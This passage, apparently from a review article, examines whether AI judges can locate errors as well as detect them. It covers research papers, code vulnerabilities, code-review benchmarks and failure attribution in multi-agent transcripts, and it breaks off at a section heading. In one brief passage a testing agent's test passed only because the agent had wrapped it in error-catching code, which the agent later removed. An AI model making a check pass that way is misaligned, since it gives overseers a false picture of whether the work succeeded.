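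If a judge is just as likely to point to a sentence after someone corrects it as before, then pointing to the uncorrected sentence is not evidence that the judge found an error. A location score therefore needs items without errors as much as a detection score does.

### Planted errors in research papers

A judge has far more places to choose from when it reads a whole research paper. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) planted errors in 713 copies of papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference. GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro listed a paper's main claims, then rewrote one or more passages so that a claim no longer held. The judges received the paper as a PDF and returned up to ten suspicious excerpts, starting with the most serious. An excerpt counted as correct if its wording was close enough to that of an affected passage, or if another model decided that the two matched.

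| Share of planted errors located | First excerpt | First three | First ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9% | 19% | 39% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 6% | 16% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 9% | 16% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 13% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 16% | 20% |

Much of the difference in the last column comes from how many excerpts each judge returned. GPT-5 and DeepSeek typically listed nine, while Gemini listed four. With only three excerpts allowed, the five judges' results are much closer.

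These errors are harder to find than typical ones because Xi and colleagues discarded any error that the model that wrote it considered too easy or could find again in a fresh session. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's remained. The scores therefore measure how well judges find errors that a strong model has overlooked. This is a reasonable test for a reviewing assistant but a poor estimate of how many ordinary errors it would catch.

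Every paper contained a planted error, and the judges gave no overall verdict, so *FLAWS* measures neither detection nor false alarms. Someone using GPT-5 would have to check eight or nine excerpts per paper for a 39% chance that one of them contains the planted error. Some of the other excerpts may contain genuine mistakes that were already in the paper.

The judges all date from 2025, and current models may do considerably better. Some newer tests of this kind don't require the judge to locate the error. *Tampered ML* (2026) gives the judge two versions of a proposed experiment, one of which has a planted flaw, and the judge only has to decide which is worse. The versions differ so little that comparing them reveals where the flaw must be. The same paper lists other benchmarks that test judges on full papers, including PaperAudit-Bench, which uses planted errors, and SPOT, which uses real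 errors from papers that needed a correction or retraction.

### Errors that have no clear place

All the planted errors described so far changed something already in a text or added something false. *JuICE* covers a wider range, because its annotators marked whatever seemed wrong to them. These annotators, 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, read 1,050 model-written stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice. Some errors were plain factual mistakes. Others were harder to define, such as a story set in Bangladesh whose character visits a coffee shop where a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall.

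The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a span F1 of 0.51, and GPT-5.5 had 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 was more selective, with a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.36. The responses had an average of seven errors each, so a reader would have learned almost nothing from a verdict on a whole response. An F1 of 0.51 combines errors that the judges didn't notice with errors that they noticed but marked differently, so it doesn't show that judges detect errors they can't locate. The judges had particular trouble with missing cultural context, as the first section described, and it isn't obvious which words an annotator should mark when something is missing.

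*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) uses GPT-4o to check whether studies of climate policy justify the assumptions behind their conclusions. This system also had trouble detecting omissions. The researchers tested it on 33 short texts, 22 in which they had rewritten the justification to make it inadequate and 11 in which they had deleted it. The system caught 19 or 20 of the rewritten justifications but only 5 of the deletions.

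Overall, the judge detected 73 to 76% of the flaws and located 64 to 70%, so the main problem was detection. The judge first searches for the relevant passage and then assesses it. When it missed an omission, the search had found nothing, and it answered "unknown" instead of reporting the passage as missing.

Judges can also flag omissions that don't matter. Peisakhovsky and colleagues told their judges to check only the facts in a summary, but one of the most common kinds of false alarm was flagging a missing detail. Every summary leaves things out, so the judge has to decide whether an omission makes the rest misleading, and there may be no specific sentence to mark as misleading.

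A judge could locate an omission by pointing to the missing content in the source. For clinical notes that lack an important finding, Zhang and Beheshti suggest requiring the judge to identify that finding in the complete version. They couldn't test this because the public test sets contain only errors in which one statement replaces another. In practice, a judge usually has no complete version to consult, but it often has a source.

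Other errors affect a whole conclusion. Besides the errors they planted, Chen and colleagues examined 40 hallucinations from an existing medical collection. Three language models marked the span they judged to be wrong in each, and they agreed closely, with an average F1 of 0.87 between pairs of models. A human expert reviewed 18 of the spans and accepted one in full and another in part. In most cases, the hallucination had reversed the study's entire conclusion. One hallucination was that the type of tibial component in a knee implant made no significant difference to alignment and that the design of the femoral component was decisive. The study had concluded the opposite. An annotator could mark either half of that sentence with equal justification, since no single word is the mistake.

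This is a small sample and one expert's opinion, but it shows that agreement between AI judges about an error's location doesn't prove that the location is right, or that there is one. If the whole claim is wrong, the correct span is the whole claim, so marking the span in a one-sentence answer adds nothing to the verdict.

A judge can still help the reader by citing the source passage that states the opposite. Yu and colleagues measured how well their system did this for the contradictions it had correctly detected. The passages it cited overlapped with those the annotators chose with an F1 of 0.55, compared with 0.36 when GPT-4o mini did everything in a single prompt.

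## Pointing to bugs in code

When a judge says that a program gives the wrong answer for a certain input, anyone can check by running the program, whereas checking a claim that a summary misstates its source requires reading the source. This should make it easier for a judge to confirm both that it has found an error in code and where the error is.

Researchers test judges on code in three settings. In fault localization, a failed test has already shown that the program has a bug, so the judge only has to find it. In vulnerability detection, the judge reads a function, a self-contained piece of a program, and decides whether it has a security flaw. It may then have to name the faulty lines. In code review, the judge reads a proposed change and comments on particular lines.

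An invented program for the library exercise will serve for all three. The symbol `//` divides and drops the remainder.

1. `books = boxes * 24 - given`
2. `shelves = books // 16 + 1`
3. `to_buy = shelves - owned`
4. `cost = to_buy * 9 + 20`

The program returns $155 instead of $146 when the library has 15 boxes, gives away 40 books and already owns six shelves, because line 2 adds a shelf for leftover books even when there are none. If the library gives away only 30 books, the remaining 330 do need 21 shelves, so $155 is correct.

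### After a test has failed

In fault localization, a failed test already shows that the code has a bug, so the judge is scored only on locating it. Older automatic methods compare the lines that run in failing tests with those that run in passing ones. They can't help with the library program, because all four of its lines run every time. A judge that reads the code can work out that 320 // 16 is 20 and that line 2 then turns it into 21.

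Information from a crash gives similar help. In *From Trace to Line*, Xi, Shao and colleagues (2025) built T2L, an agent that looks for vulnerabilities in real open-source projects. It uses the crash point and the stack trace, a list of the functions running at the time, to narrow its search from whole modules to single lines. On 50 expert-checked cases, it reached up to 58.0% for detection and 54.8% for locating lines.

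These scores are much closer together than those in *C2-Faith*, but one shouldn't be subtracted from the other. No whole number of cases out of 50 makes 54.8%, so the line score must be calculated some other way, perhaps by counting individual lines or averaging several runs. The crash also doesn't show where the bug is, because a program stops where it can no longer continue, and the mistake that caused the crash may be in a different function.

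### Vulnerable functions and vulnerable lines

Shu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities*, tested the same models on detecting vulnerable functions and on locating vulnerable lines. They used security fixes in seven programming languages, counting each function as vulnerable before the fix and safe after it. They counted the lines the fix deleted or replaced as the vulnerable ones. The best model, a version of GPT-4o they had trained further on such examples, classified 72% of functions correctly and had an F1 of 0.66 for lines.

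The small gap between the two scores is hard to interpret because their baselines are very different. Half of the functions were vulnerable, so a coin flip would be right 50% of the time. About one line in seven was vulnerable, so a model that marked every line would have an F1 of about 0.25. GPT-4o was, if anything, further above the baseline for lines. However, the line test contained only vulnerable functions, so the model couldn't lose points for marking lines in safe ones. The functions were also short, averaging 22 lines.

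The labels also leave out bugs that were fixed only by adding lines. Such a fix leaves no old line to call vulnerable, so Shu and colleagues dropped those functions from the line test. Their totals imply that they dropped about 2,000 of 10,133 vulnerable functions, mostly or entirely for this reason. For example, a developer could fix the library program by adding a line after line 2 that removes a shelf when the books fill the shelves exactly. The bug would be the same, but the test would exclude it. Omissions are hard to label here, as they are in translations and summaries, and they make up as much as a fifth of the vulnerabilities.

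Vulnerable code and its patched version form a natural pair, like the clinical notes that Zhang and Beheshti used. Shu and colleagues report 72% accuracy on single functions, not pairs. If the model never gets both versions of a pair wrong, 72% accuracy would mean that it gets both right in 44% of pairs and gives them the same verdict in the other 56%. The 44% is well above the 25% expected from coin flips, but the model would still usually be unable to tell a vulnerable function from its fixed version.

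Scoring only the verdict can also hide wrong locations. In ZeroPath's *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*, Claude Opus 4.6 found 25 to 29% of the known vulnerabilities in 435 C functions, depending on the prompt and tools. In the noisiest setup, about 60% of all functions had at least one potentially spurious finding. If ZeroPath had asked only whether each function was vulnerable, those findings would have counted as successful detections. Assuming the 60% refers to the same 435 functions, the detection rate would have been at least 60%, with more than half of the detections based on the wrong problem.

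This implies a gap of more than 30 points, about as large as in *C2-Faith*. It may be an overestimate, because some of the extra findings could be real flaws that nobody had recorded. ZeroPath also sells security tools, and its conclusion that the model needs a larger system around it suits its business. Anthropic has released much stronger models since.

*X-LocVul* (2026), an audit of systems that detect, locate and explain vulnerabilities in turn, also warns that a system can judge correctly whether a function is vulnerable and still be unreliable at locating the vulnerability. One problem it examines is that a model writing out the faulty line, instead of giving its number, may write a line that isn't in the program. An earlier system, LocVul, prevents this by matching the model's output to a line in the source code. The matched line may still be the wrong one, so the audit checks separately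 whether matching makes locations more accurate.

### Matching a comment to a known bug

A code reviewer usually writes comments without giving a separate verdict. To score those comments, a benchmark needs an answer key of known issues and a rule for deciding whether a comment refers to one of them. Suppose the key for the library program has one issue, the extra shelf on line 2. Three invented comments show how much the score depends on the rule.

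| Comment | Attached to | Matches by line | Matches by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Adds a shelf even when no books are left over" | Line 2 | Yes | Yes |
| "Charges $9 too much when the books fill the shelves exactly" | Line 4 | No | Yes |
| "Give the number 16 a name" | Line 2 | Yes | No |

If comments are matched to the bug by line alone, the comment about naming counts as correct even though it is unrelated to the bug. The comment on line 4 counts as correct when only meaning is matched, but the programmer still has to trace the overcharge back to line 2.

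*SWR-Bench* (2025) matches comments by meaning. The reviewer sees a whole pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a project, and another model checks whether the reviewer's report covers each issue in the key. This replaced older measures of how similarly two comments are worded, which are weak evidence of whether they identify the same problem. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025), with 601 review tasks from 70 Python projects, combines fixed rules for checking the location with a model's assessment of the comment. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, checks both more loosely. It counts an issue as found if the reviewer identifies the same underlying problem in the same code path, which would probably include the comment on line 4.

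None of these rules alone measures the gap between detecting an error and locating it. A benchmark could approximate that gap by scoring the same comments twice, first for the share of known issues that the reviewer describes correctly, then for the share that it also attaches to the right line.

The source of the answer key matters just as much. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), an independent benchmark, uses issues that people had flagged in 350 pull requests from active open-source projects as its answer key. Eight leading models found only 15 to 31% of these issues when they saw just the changed code. Another model judged whether their findings matched the flagged issues, and Kumar validated this matching at a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

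Kumar concludes that AI review is far below the level of human experts, but the models' low scores don't establish how large the difference is. The key consists of the original human reviewers' comments, so those reviewers would score 100% by definition. A second human reviewer might also miss many of the first one's comments, just as annotators of translations often disagreed about which words to mark. A fairer test would give the same pull requests to new human reviewers who hadn't seen the key. Some of the models' unmatched comments may also have been about real bugs that the original reviewers missed.

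Companies that sell review tools have a reason to choose favourable tests. According to DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, the review tool Greptile scored 82% in its maker's benchmark but 45% when another vendor, Augment Code, tested it on the same five projects. Greptile's benchmark had only 50 data points, but a 37-point drop is too large to blame on the small sample alone. DeepSource also sells review tools, so it isn't neutral.

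### GitHub's ReviewBench

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, published its own benchmark, *ReviewBench*, in October 2026. Zhou and Carderera de Diego (2026) describe it as a set of representative pull requests with an answer key drawn from several sources. LangChain has a different benchmark with the same name.

*GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the GitHub version contains 219 proposed changes from open-source projects. At a budget of $3 per review, the best single-model setup caught 61.3% of critical bugs, and a combination of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught 66.2%. These figures are about twice Kumar's highest, but the tests differ in almost every respect. GitHub used newer models and counted only critical bugs, while Kumar's answer key included anything people had flagged.

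An answer key with several sources should be more complete than one based only on human comments. But if one of the sources is an AI reviewer that also takes the test, its recall will be too high. Suppose a key has 100 bugs, 45 of which came from reviewer A. Reviewers A and B each find 22 (40%) of the 55 bugs from other sources. If A also finds its own 45 again and B finds 40% of them, A's recall is 67% and B's is 40%. The reviewers did equally well on the bugs that neither had supplied, so the 27-point difference comes entirely from the key. A fair comparison would exclude the bugs that only A had reported, or at least give A's recall on the others separately.

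The key omits any bug that no source reported, so even B's recall could be too high. As with translations, precision could be too low if comments about real bugs outside the key count as false alarms.

GitHub combines several reviewers because they don't all catch the same bugs. If one reviewer catches a bug with probability p, at least one of n independent reviewers catches it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.6, that is 84% with two reviewers and 94% with three. In practice, the benefit shrinks after the third run of the same model, because some bugs are hard for that model on every run.

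More reviewers also raise more false alarms. 송 (2026), in *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다*, gives GitHub's example of three reviewers checking a change to a shop's product cache, its temporary store of product data. All three noticed that the code gave an expiry time in seconds where the cache expected milliseconds. Two noticed that the cache would keep a product's old name after someone changed it. One wrongly warned that the program would crash if a product was missing. Which of these issues the system publishes depends on how many reviewers must report an issue first.

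| Reports needed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% |

The best threshold differs between pull requests, so voting can't always separate real bugs from false alarms. Here, the evidence against the false alarm was in a file the change hadn't touched, which already handled missing products. A reviewer given only the changed lines has no access to that evidence, so GitHub's more expensive tiers add a reviewer that can open other files and check each finding.

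In GitHub's tests, 75% of the comments from its middle tier, Balanced, pointed to real issues. GitHub estimates that Balanced caught 61% of issues and that the top tier, Max, caught 67%. The share of bugs caught in live code is always an estimate, because nobody has a full list of them. The two tiers' figures are also hard to compare, because GitHub tested Balanced on a much larger and more varied set of pull requests, and Max only on internal ones from GitHub and Microsoft.

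### Finding logic bugs by triggering them

Automatic tools are good at noticing crashes, but a logic bug rarely causes one. The program runs normally while breaking a rule that it should obey, as when the library program charges for a shelf that nobody needs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using a language model to find such bugs. (An oracle, in this sense, is a way of telling that a program has misbehaved.)

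- In agentic code review, the model explores the code, forms hypotheses about bugs and tests them.
- In an informal correctness proof, it tries to show by ordinary argument that the code obeys its rules.
- In fuzzing, it helps a tool that runs the program on large numbers of generated inputs.
- In symbolic execution, it directs an engine that treats the inputs as unknowns and works out which values lead to which behaviour.

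*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the test, which used 21 known bugs from four software projects, including the database SQLite. The researchers gave the model the source code from before each fix. The model had three runs for each bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. It got credit if any input produced different results in the unfixed and fixed versions. In half of the trials, the researchers also told the model which rule the code broke.

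| Bugs found by Claude Mythos 5, out of 21 | Code only | Code and rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the engine |

The simplest methods worked best. Anthropic's researchers say models are good at inferring what code is supposed to do, which lets them form and test hypotheses about where it goes wrong. The symbolic execution trial supports this. The model had already noticed 13 bugs by reading, but the engine confirmed only two, so the added tool limited the result. Fuzzing requires someone to tell the tool which outputs are wrong, but that can't fully explain its poor result, because fuzzing found only one bug even when the model knew the rule.

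Giving the model the rule almost doubled the number of bugs that agentic review found. The rule specifies what to look for but not which line breaks it, so the main difficulty was probably recognizing that the behaviour was wrong. The results on long proofs were the opposite, since judges often detected an error but named the wrong step. However, a rule can also hint at the location, for example if only one part of the program handles the values it mentions.

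Newer models are much better at this. With agentic review and no rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the bugs had been public since 2016, so the models may have seen them in training. But the researchers also used AI to find bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler and part of Linux that no model could have memorized, because they had not been disclosed before.

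The study doesn't measure location directly, because the model never had to name a line. Anthropic assumed that a model that submitted a successful input had reasoned correctly about the broken rule. This seems reasonable, since fuzzing rarely triggered the bugs, but with 1,000 attempts and no penalty for failures, some successes may have been lucky. The study also couldn't measure a false-alarm rate, because every program contained a bug.

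### What running the code can confirm

An input that triggers a bug is better evidence than a judge's verdict, because anyone can check it. With such an input, a judge can also test where it thinks the bug is by changing that line and running the program again. If the output is still wrong, the judge can look elsewhere. A judge that reads a proof or a translation usually has no such feedback, which is the main reason to expect a smaller gap between detection and location in code. There is still little direct evidence of a smaller gap, since hardly any of these studies report detection and location for the same items.

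Running the program doesn't always show where the bug is either, because a change to the wrong line can make a failing test pass. Suppose a judge blames line 3 of the library program and subtracts one more shelf there. The program now returns $146, and the failing test passes. But it also returns $146 for 330 books, where the right answer is $155, so a second test would show that the judge blamed the wrong line.

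If the judge blames line 1 and subtracts one book there, more tests won't distinguish that fix from one on line 2. With 319 books instead of 320, line 2 gives 20 shelves, and the program returns the right cost for every order. Most programmers would still say that the bug was on line 2, because the fix on line 1 means that `books` no longer holds the number of books. If a benchmark's answer key comes from the lines that a developer changed, it may record only one of two places where a fix would work equally well.

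In an earlier Anthropic project, an agent that wrote tests for Python packages found a real bug in `numpy.random.wald`, a function that draws random numbers, but proposed the wrong fix. The failing test had confirmed that there was a bug, but not the agent's explanation of it. The researchers themselves traced the error to a numerically unstable calculation, in which small rounding errors grow large.

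A test can also pass for the wrong reason. In another run, the agent's test passed because the agent had wrapped the whole test in code that catches errors. When the agent noticed this and removed the wrapper, the test failed and revealed a bug.

Checking many claimed bugs also takes time. Pogorelec mentions a study by the security company Forescout in which automated analysis of networking software produced 312 distinct candidate bugs in about 10 hours. Researchers spent about 80 more hours validating them, or roughly 15 minutes each, and confirmed 99.

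## Finding the step that made an agent fail

When an agent fails a task, a wrong final answer or a failed test is enough to detect the failure without a judge, as in fault localization for code. The developer then wants to know which step to fix in a transcript that may be a hundred steps long. Researchers call this problem failure attribution.

Every transcript in these studies comes from a failed run, so the studies can't measure the gap between how well judges detect errors and how well they locate them, or how often judges raise false alarms on successful runs. The closest comparison from *C2-Faith* is the share of flagged errors that judges located correctly, which was 63 to 72%.

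Most of this research covers multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents with different roles take turns. Agent-level accuracy is the share of runs in which the judge identifies the agent at fault, and step-level accuracy is the share in which it identifies the exact step that caused the failure.

### What makes a step decisive

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition of the decisive step. It is the earliest mistake whose correction, with the earlier steps unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success. In symbols, let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run with the mistake at step t corrected. For a failed run, the decisive step is the smallest t for which Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0.

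This claim is about a run that never took place, and it can be true of more than one step. For example, a library might ask a team of agents to order 14 shelves that will arrive by Friday.

1. The planner asks the searcher for the cheapest shelf that holds 16 books.
2. The searcher reports one for $9.
3. The planner asks the checker to compare the offer with the library's request.
4. The checker approves the offer.
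5. The buyer places the order.

The supplier's page gave a delivery time of ten days, so the shelves would arrive late. The planner could have passed on the deadline in step 1, the searcher could have reported the delivery time in step 2, and the checker could have looked it up in step 4. Any one of these corrections would probably have made the run succeed, so the decisive step is step 1, the earliest.

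*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark TraceElephant, which instead defines the decisive step as the one at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching an error, the run counts as recoverable until that agent misses it. Here, that makes step 4 decisive. A judge that answered "step 4" would be right under this rule but three steps off under the other benchmark's.

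The original definition is also ambiguous about what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If someone corrects all the later steps too, the first mistake almost always counts as decisive, even if it was harmless. If the agents instead continue on their own, success depends partly on chance, so how decisive a mistake is becomes a matter of degree. For example, the run might succeed seven times out of ten after the correction.

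### Three ways of asking

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs on questions that require research and the use of tools. An algorithm assembled the teams of agents for 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system that people designed by hand, and have 5 to 130 steps. The researchers questioned judges in three ways:

- Whole transcript: the judge reads everything, then names an agent and a step.
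- Step by step: the judge reads one more step at a time and says whether it contains a mistake. The first "yes" is the answer.
- Halving: the judge says which half of the transcript contains the mistake, then does the same for that half until one step is left.

The next table gives the original scores, which are now mainly of historical interest. Each is the average of the judge's scores with and without knowing the task's correct answer.

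| GPT-4o on Who&When | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 53% | 13% | 54% | 4% |
| Step by step | 31% | 20% | 34% | 8% |
| Halving | 37% | 20% | 44% | 7% |
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |

Of the three methods, reading the whole transcript was the most accurate for identifying the agent at fault but the least accurate for identifying the step. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge needs the whole transcript to assign blame but has trouble picking out one detail from a long text. On the longest runs, with 93 or more steps, all three methods almost never located the error.

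They also report that judges reading the whole transcript named the step less accurately than random guessing, but their random baseline looks too high. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured 12% for random guessing on the same 126 short runs. That figure is more plausible because the runs have about nine steps each, and it would put GPT-4o's 13% at about chance.

Later results don't support a general preference for the step-by-step method. Zhao and colleagues tried all three methods on ten models. For seven of them, reading the whole transcript was best or tied for best at naming the step that caused the failure, though most of the differences were small. Reading the whole transcript also beat the other two methods in TraceElephant. Chen and colleagues think this may be because their transcripts are longer, which makes the later questions in the step-by-step method very long.

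### Scores in 2026

Judges have improved a lot since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports scores for five large models on part of Who&When, where the short runs averaged 9 steps and the long ones 29. The paper mainly studies what small models encode internally about the failing step but don't output.

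| | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |

Judging from the percentages, the test used only 63 short runs and 28 long ones. The best score on the long runs, 39%, is 11 out of 28, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 58%. The samples are too small to rank the models reliably, but the difference from the 2025 scores is too large to be sampling error.

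The difference in accuracy between naming the agent and naming the step is much larger on long runs. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 of the 28 long runs but the right step in only 10. Magentic-One has only five agents, so each one acts many times in a long run, and knowing which agent failed leaves many steps to choose from. Guessing may also explain part of the agent scores, because Magentic-One's web browser is the agent most often at fault.

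*CatchBench* uses a larger sample of all 126 short runs. Eight of its eleven language-model judges named the exact step in 33 to 45% of these runs. Zhao and colleagues also had the judges rank the steps, which shows how often the labelled step was among the top three. The table includes some of those judges, two newer models the researchers tested later, and three methods that don't use a language model.

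| | Right step ranked first | Right step in top three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (two runs) | 45–48% | 76–79% |
| Claude Opus 5 (two runs) | 45–48% | 78–79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33% | 58% |
| Trained ranker using features of the run | 21% | 61% |
| Earliest steps first | 16% | 52% |
| Random order | 12% | 35% |

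A further run of GPT-6 Astra reached 50%. A shortlist of three steps covers about a third of a typical short run, and listing the first three would include the labelled one 52% of the time. GPT-5.5 beats this rule of picking the earliest steps by 29 points on its first choice but by only 15 on its top three, so its top-three score is less impressive, even though it is higher.

Near misses on long runs need the same caution. When GPT-4o read the whole transcript, its score rose from 4% to 12% if Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within one step of the label, and to 43% if they accepted any within five. But the wider window can cover 11 steps, more than a third of an average long run.

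Zhao and colleagues also limited each step shown to the judges to 1,500 characters. This shortened about a quarter of the steps and affected 108 of the 126 runs, so the judges may have missed some errors because the evidence had been cut.

Several specialized methods first turn the transcript into a graph of which steps depend on which. One such method, from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), named the right step in 52% of short runs and 29% of long ones. The best models in October scored about the same on short runs without a graph, and some scored higher on long ones. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports the best step-level results on Who&When, beating the previous record on long runs by 3.45 points, or two more runs out of 58.

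### What a fuller record adds

Who&When's transcripts contain what each agent wrote but not everything it read. In the shelf example, such a transcript wouldn't show whether the searcher saw the Friday deadline. If the searcher saw only the planner's message, it did what the planner asked, but if it also saw the library's request, it ignored part of that request.

TraceElephant records the inputs as well. It contains 220 failed runs from three systems, including one that fixes software. Chen and colleagues gave a judge tools for searching the record, then removed parts of the record to see which ones mattered. The judge was apparently GPT-4o, so the differences between scores are more informative than the scores.

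| What the judge could look up | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Without details of the system's design and settings | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The full record raised step-level accuracy by 13 points, a 76% relative increase. Some of the low scores on Who&When are therefore probably due to missing evidence, not only weak judges. A company that debugs its own agents usually has this evidence.

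Even with the full record, the judge had trouble finding early errors in one of the systems, Magentic-One. It located 8% of the decisive steps that fell in the first third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may have no visible effects until much later, while a late error tends to leave an obvious contradiction or a failed command nearby.

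### How much the labels could explain

The three experts who labelled Who&When also had trouble. They spent a total of 84 hours on the 184 runs and marked 15 to 30% of their own labels as uncertain, then discussed those labels until they agreed. Chen and colleagues later concluded that in at least 21% of the runs, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from outputs alone.

Wang and colleagues describe a case in which the task required something within a five-minute walk. The failure became visible at step 19, but it was unclear whether the planning agent was at fault at step 14 or the browsing agent, which overlooked the requirement at step 16. A judge that chose a different agent than the annotators did would be wrong on both measures, even though its answer might be reasonable. Liao and colleagues' method includes explicit rules for dividing blame between the agent that writes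 a plan and the agent that carries it out. Such rules can raise a judge's score by matching the annotators' conventions, without making the judge better at finding causes.

TraceElephant gives a rough idea of how well a second expert would do. Before discussion, its annotators' agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent. If the calculation treated all disagreements about the step alike, two annotators named the same step in about two-thirds of runs.

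These figures give a rough estimate of how much of the shortfall comes from the labels. The best judge in October missed the labelled step in 48% of short runs and 61% of long ones. If judges fail on every run with an unclear cause (21% of runs), those runs account for 44% of the misses on short runs and about a third on long ones. If an expert would match the label only two-thirds of the time, a judge as good as an expert would still miss 33% of runs, which would account for about 70% of the misses on short runs and 55% on long ones.

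Both estimates could be too high. Judges will match some doubtful labels by luck, and labels that experts have discussed should be more reliable than one expert's first attempt. The second estimate also uses an agreement rate from different runs with a different definition. But 21% is a minimum, and unclear causes are probably more common in long runs. Doubtful labels could plausibly explain around half of the shortfall, but it would be surprising if they explained all of it.

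The judges' consistency gives mixed evidence about whether their misses are errors. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge 126 agent runs twice in the same way, and it named a different step the second time in only 9 of them. It missed the labeled step in 69 runs each time, so most of its misses are stable choices of some other step, which could be a defensible alternative or a repeated error. DeepSeek-R1 was less consistent. It scored 41% both when reading the whole transcript and when using halving, but it named the same step with both methods in only about half of the runs. A different annotation rule can't explain why its answers changed with the form of the question.

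### Running the agent again from a repaired step

The direct way to test whether a step caused a failure is to correct it and let the agent continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript isn't enough to tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. They cite an earlier study of 150 runs, which found that failures to verify work were also common in successful runs. A judge that blames a missing check may therefore be identifying a real fault that didn't cause the failure.

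A convincing test would rerun the agent several times from the repaired step, because agents behave differently from one attempt to the next. It would also need comparison runs without a repair, since some might succeed anyway, and runs with a repair at a different step. In the shelf example, repairing any one of steps 1, 2 and 4 should make the run succeed, so a judge that named any of the three could get credit.

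Re-running couldn't settle which of those three steps is to blame, because that depends on the rule. The result also depends on the correction. A correction that reveals the final answer could make a run succeed from almost any step, so almost every step would look decisive.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe two existing tests of this kind. DoVer edits a plan or message at a saved point and resumes the run. Who&When Pro replays a run up to a chosen step and inserts one error there, a method that has produced 12,326 labelled failures. The locations of these errors don't depend on anyone's opinion, but the errors are planted rather than natural.

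Re-running steps has so far helped judges only a little. When Chen and colleagues let their judge check its guesses by replaying steps, the number of correctly located steps rose from 67 to 73 out of 220. The replays mostly covered single steps, so longer continuations might help more.

A replay can also differ from the original run without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment at 24 points and continued from each one with a fixed program in place of a model. The environment's tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same point always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved data left out the position of the random-number generator. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original.

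None of these differences changed the final grade, so measuring only success or failure would not have revealed the problem. Nobody has measured whether such differences change what a real agent does next. Exact replay may be impossible with models that run on another company's servers, so researchers would have to compare success rates over many continuations instead.

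## When the verdict is right and the stated reason is wrong

A judge that explains its verdict can reject a flawed answer for a flaw the answer doesn't have. Suppose a judge reads the library solution, in which step 3 wrongly gives 320 ÷ 16 as 25, and rejects it for leaving out the delivery charge. The verdict is right, but step 6 does include the $20 charge. A benchmark that scores only verdicts would count this as a successful detection. Someone who reads the critique and finds the charge in step 6 may conclude that the solution is fine.

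Researchers can notice the judge's mistake only if they know what the real error is. They plant an error or have experts describe one, and then a person or another model decides whether the critique describes the same error. The decision can be difficult when a critique is true but describes a consequence of the error, as "The library buys too many shelves" does for the error in step 3. As in code review, a critique also counts as wrong if it describes a real flaw that is missing from the answer key.

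### The discriminator-critique gap

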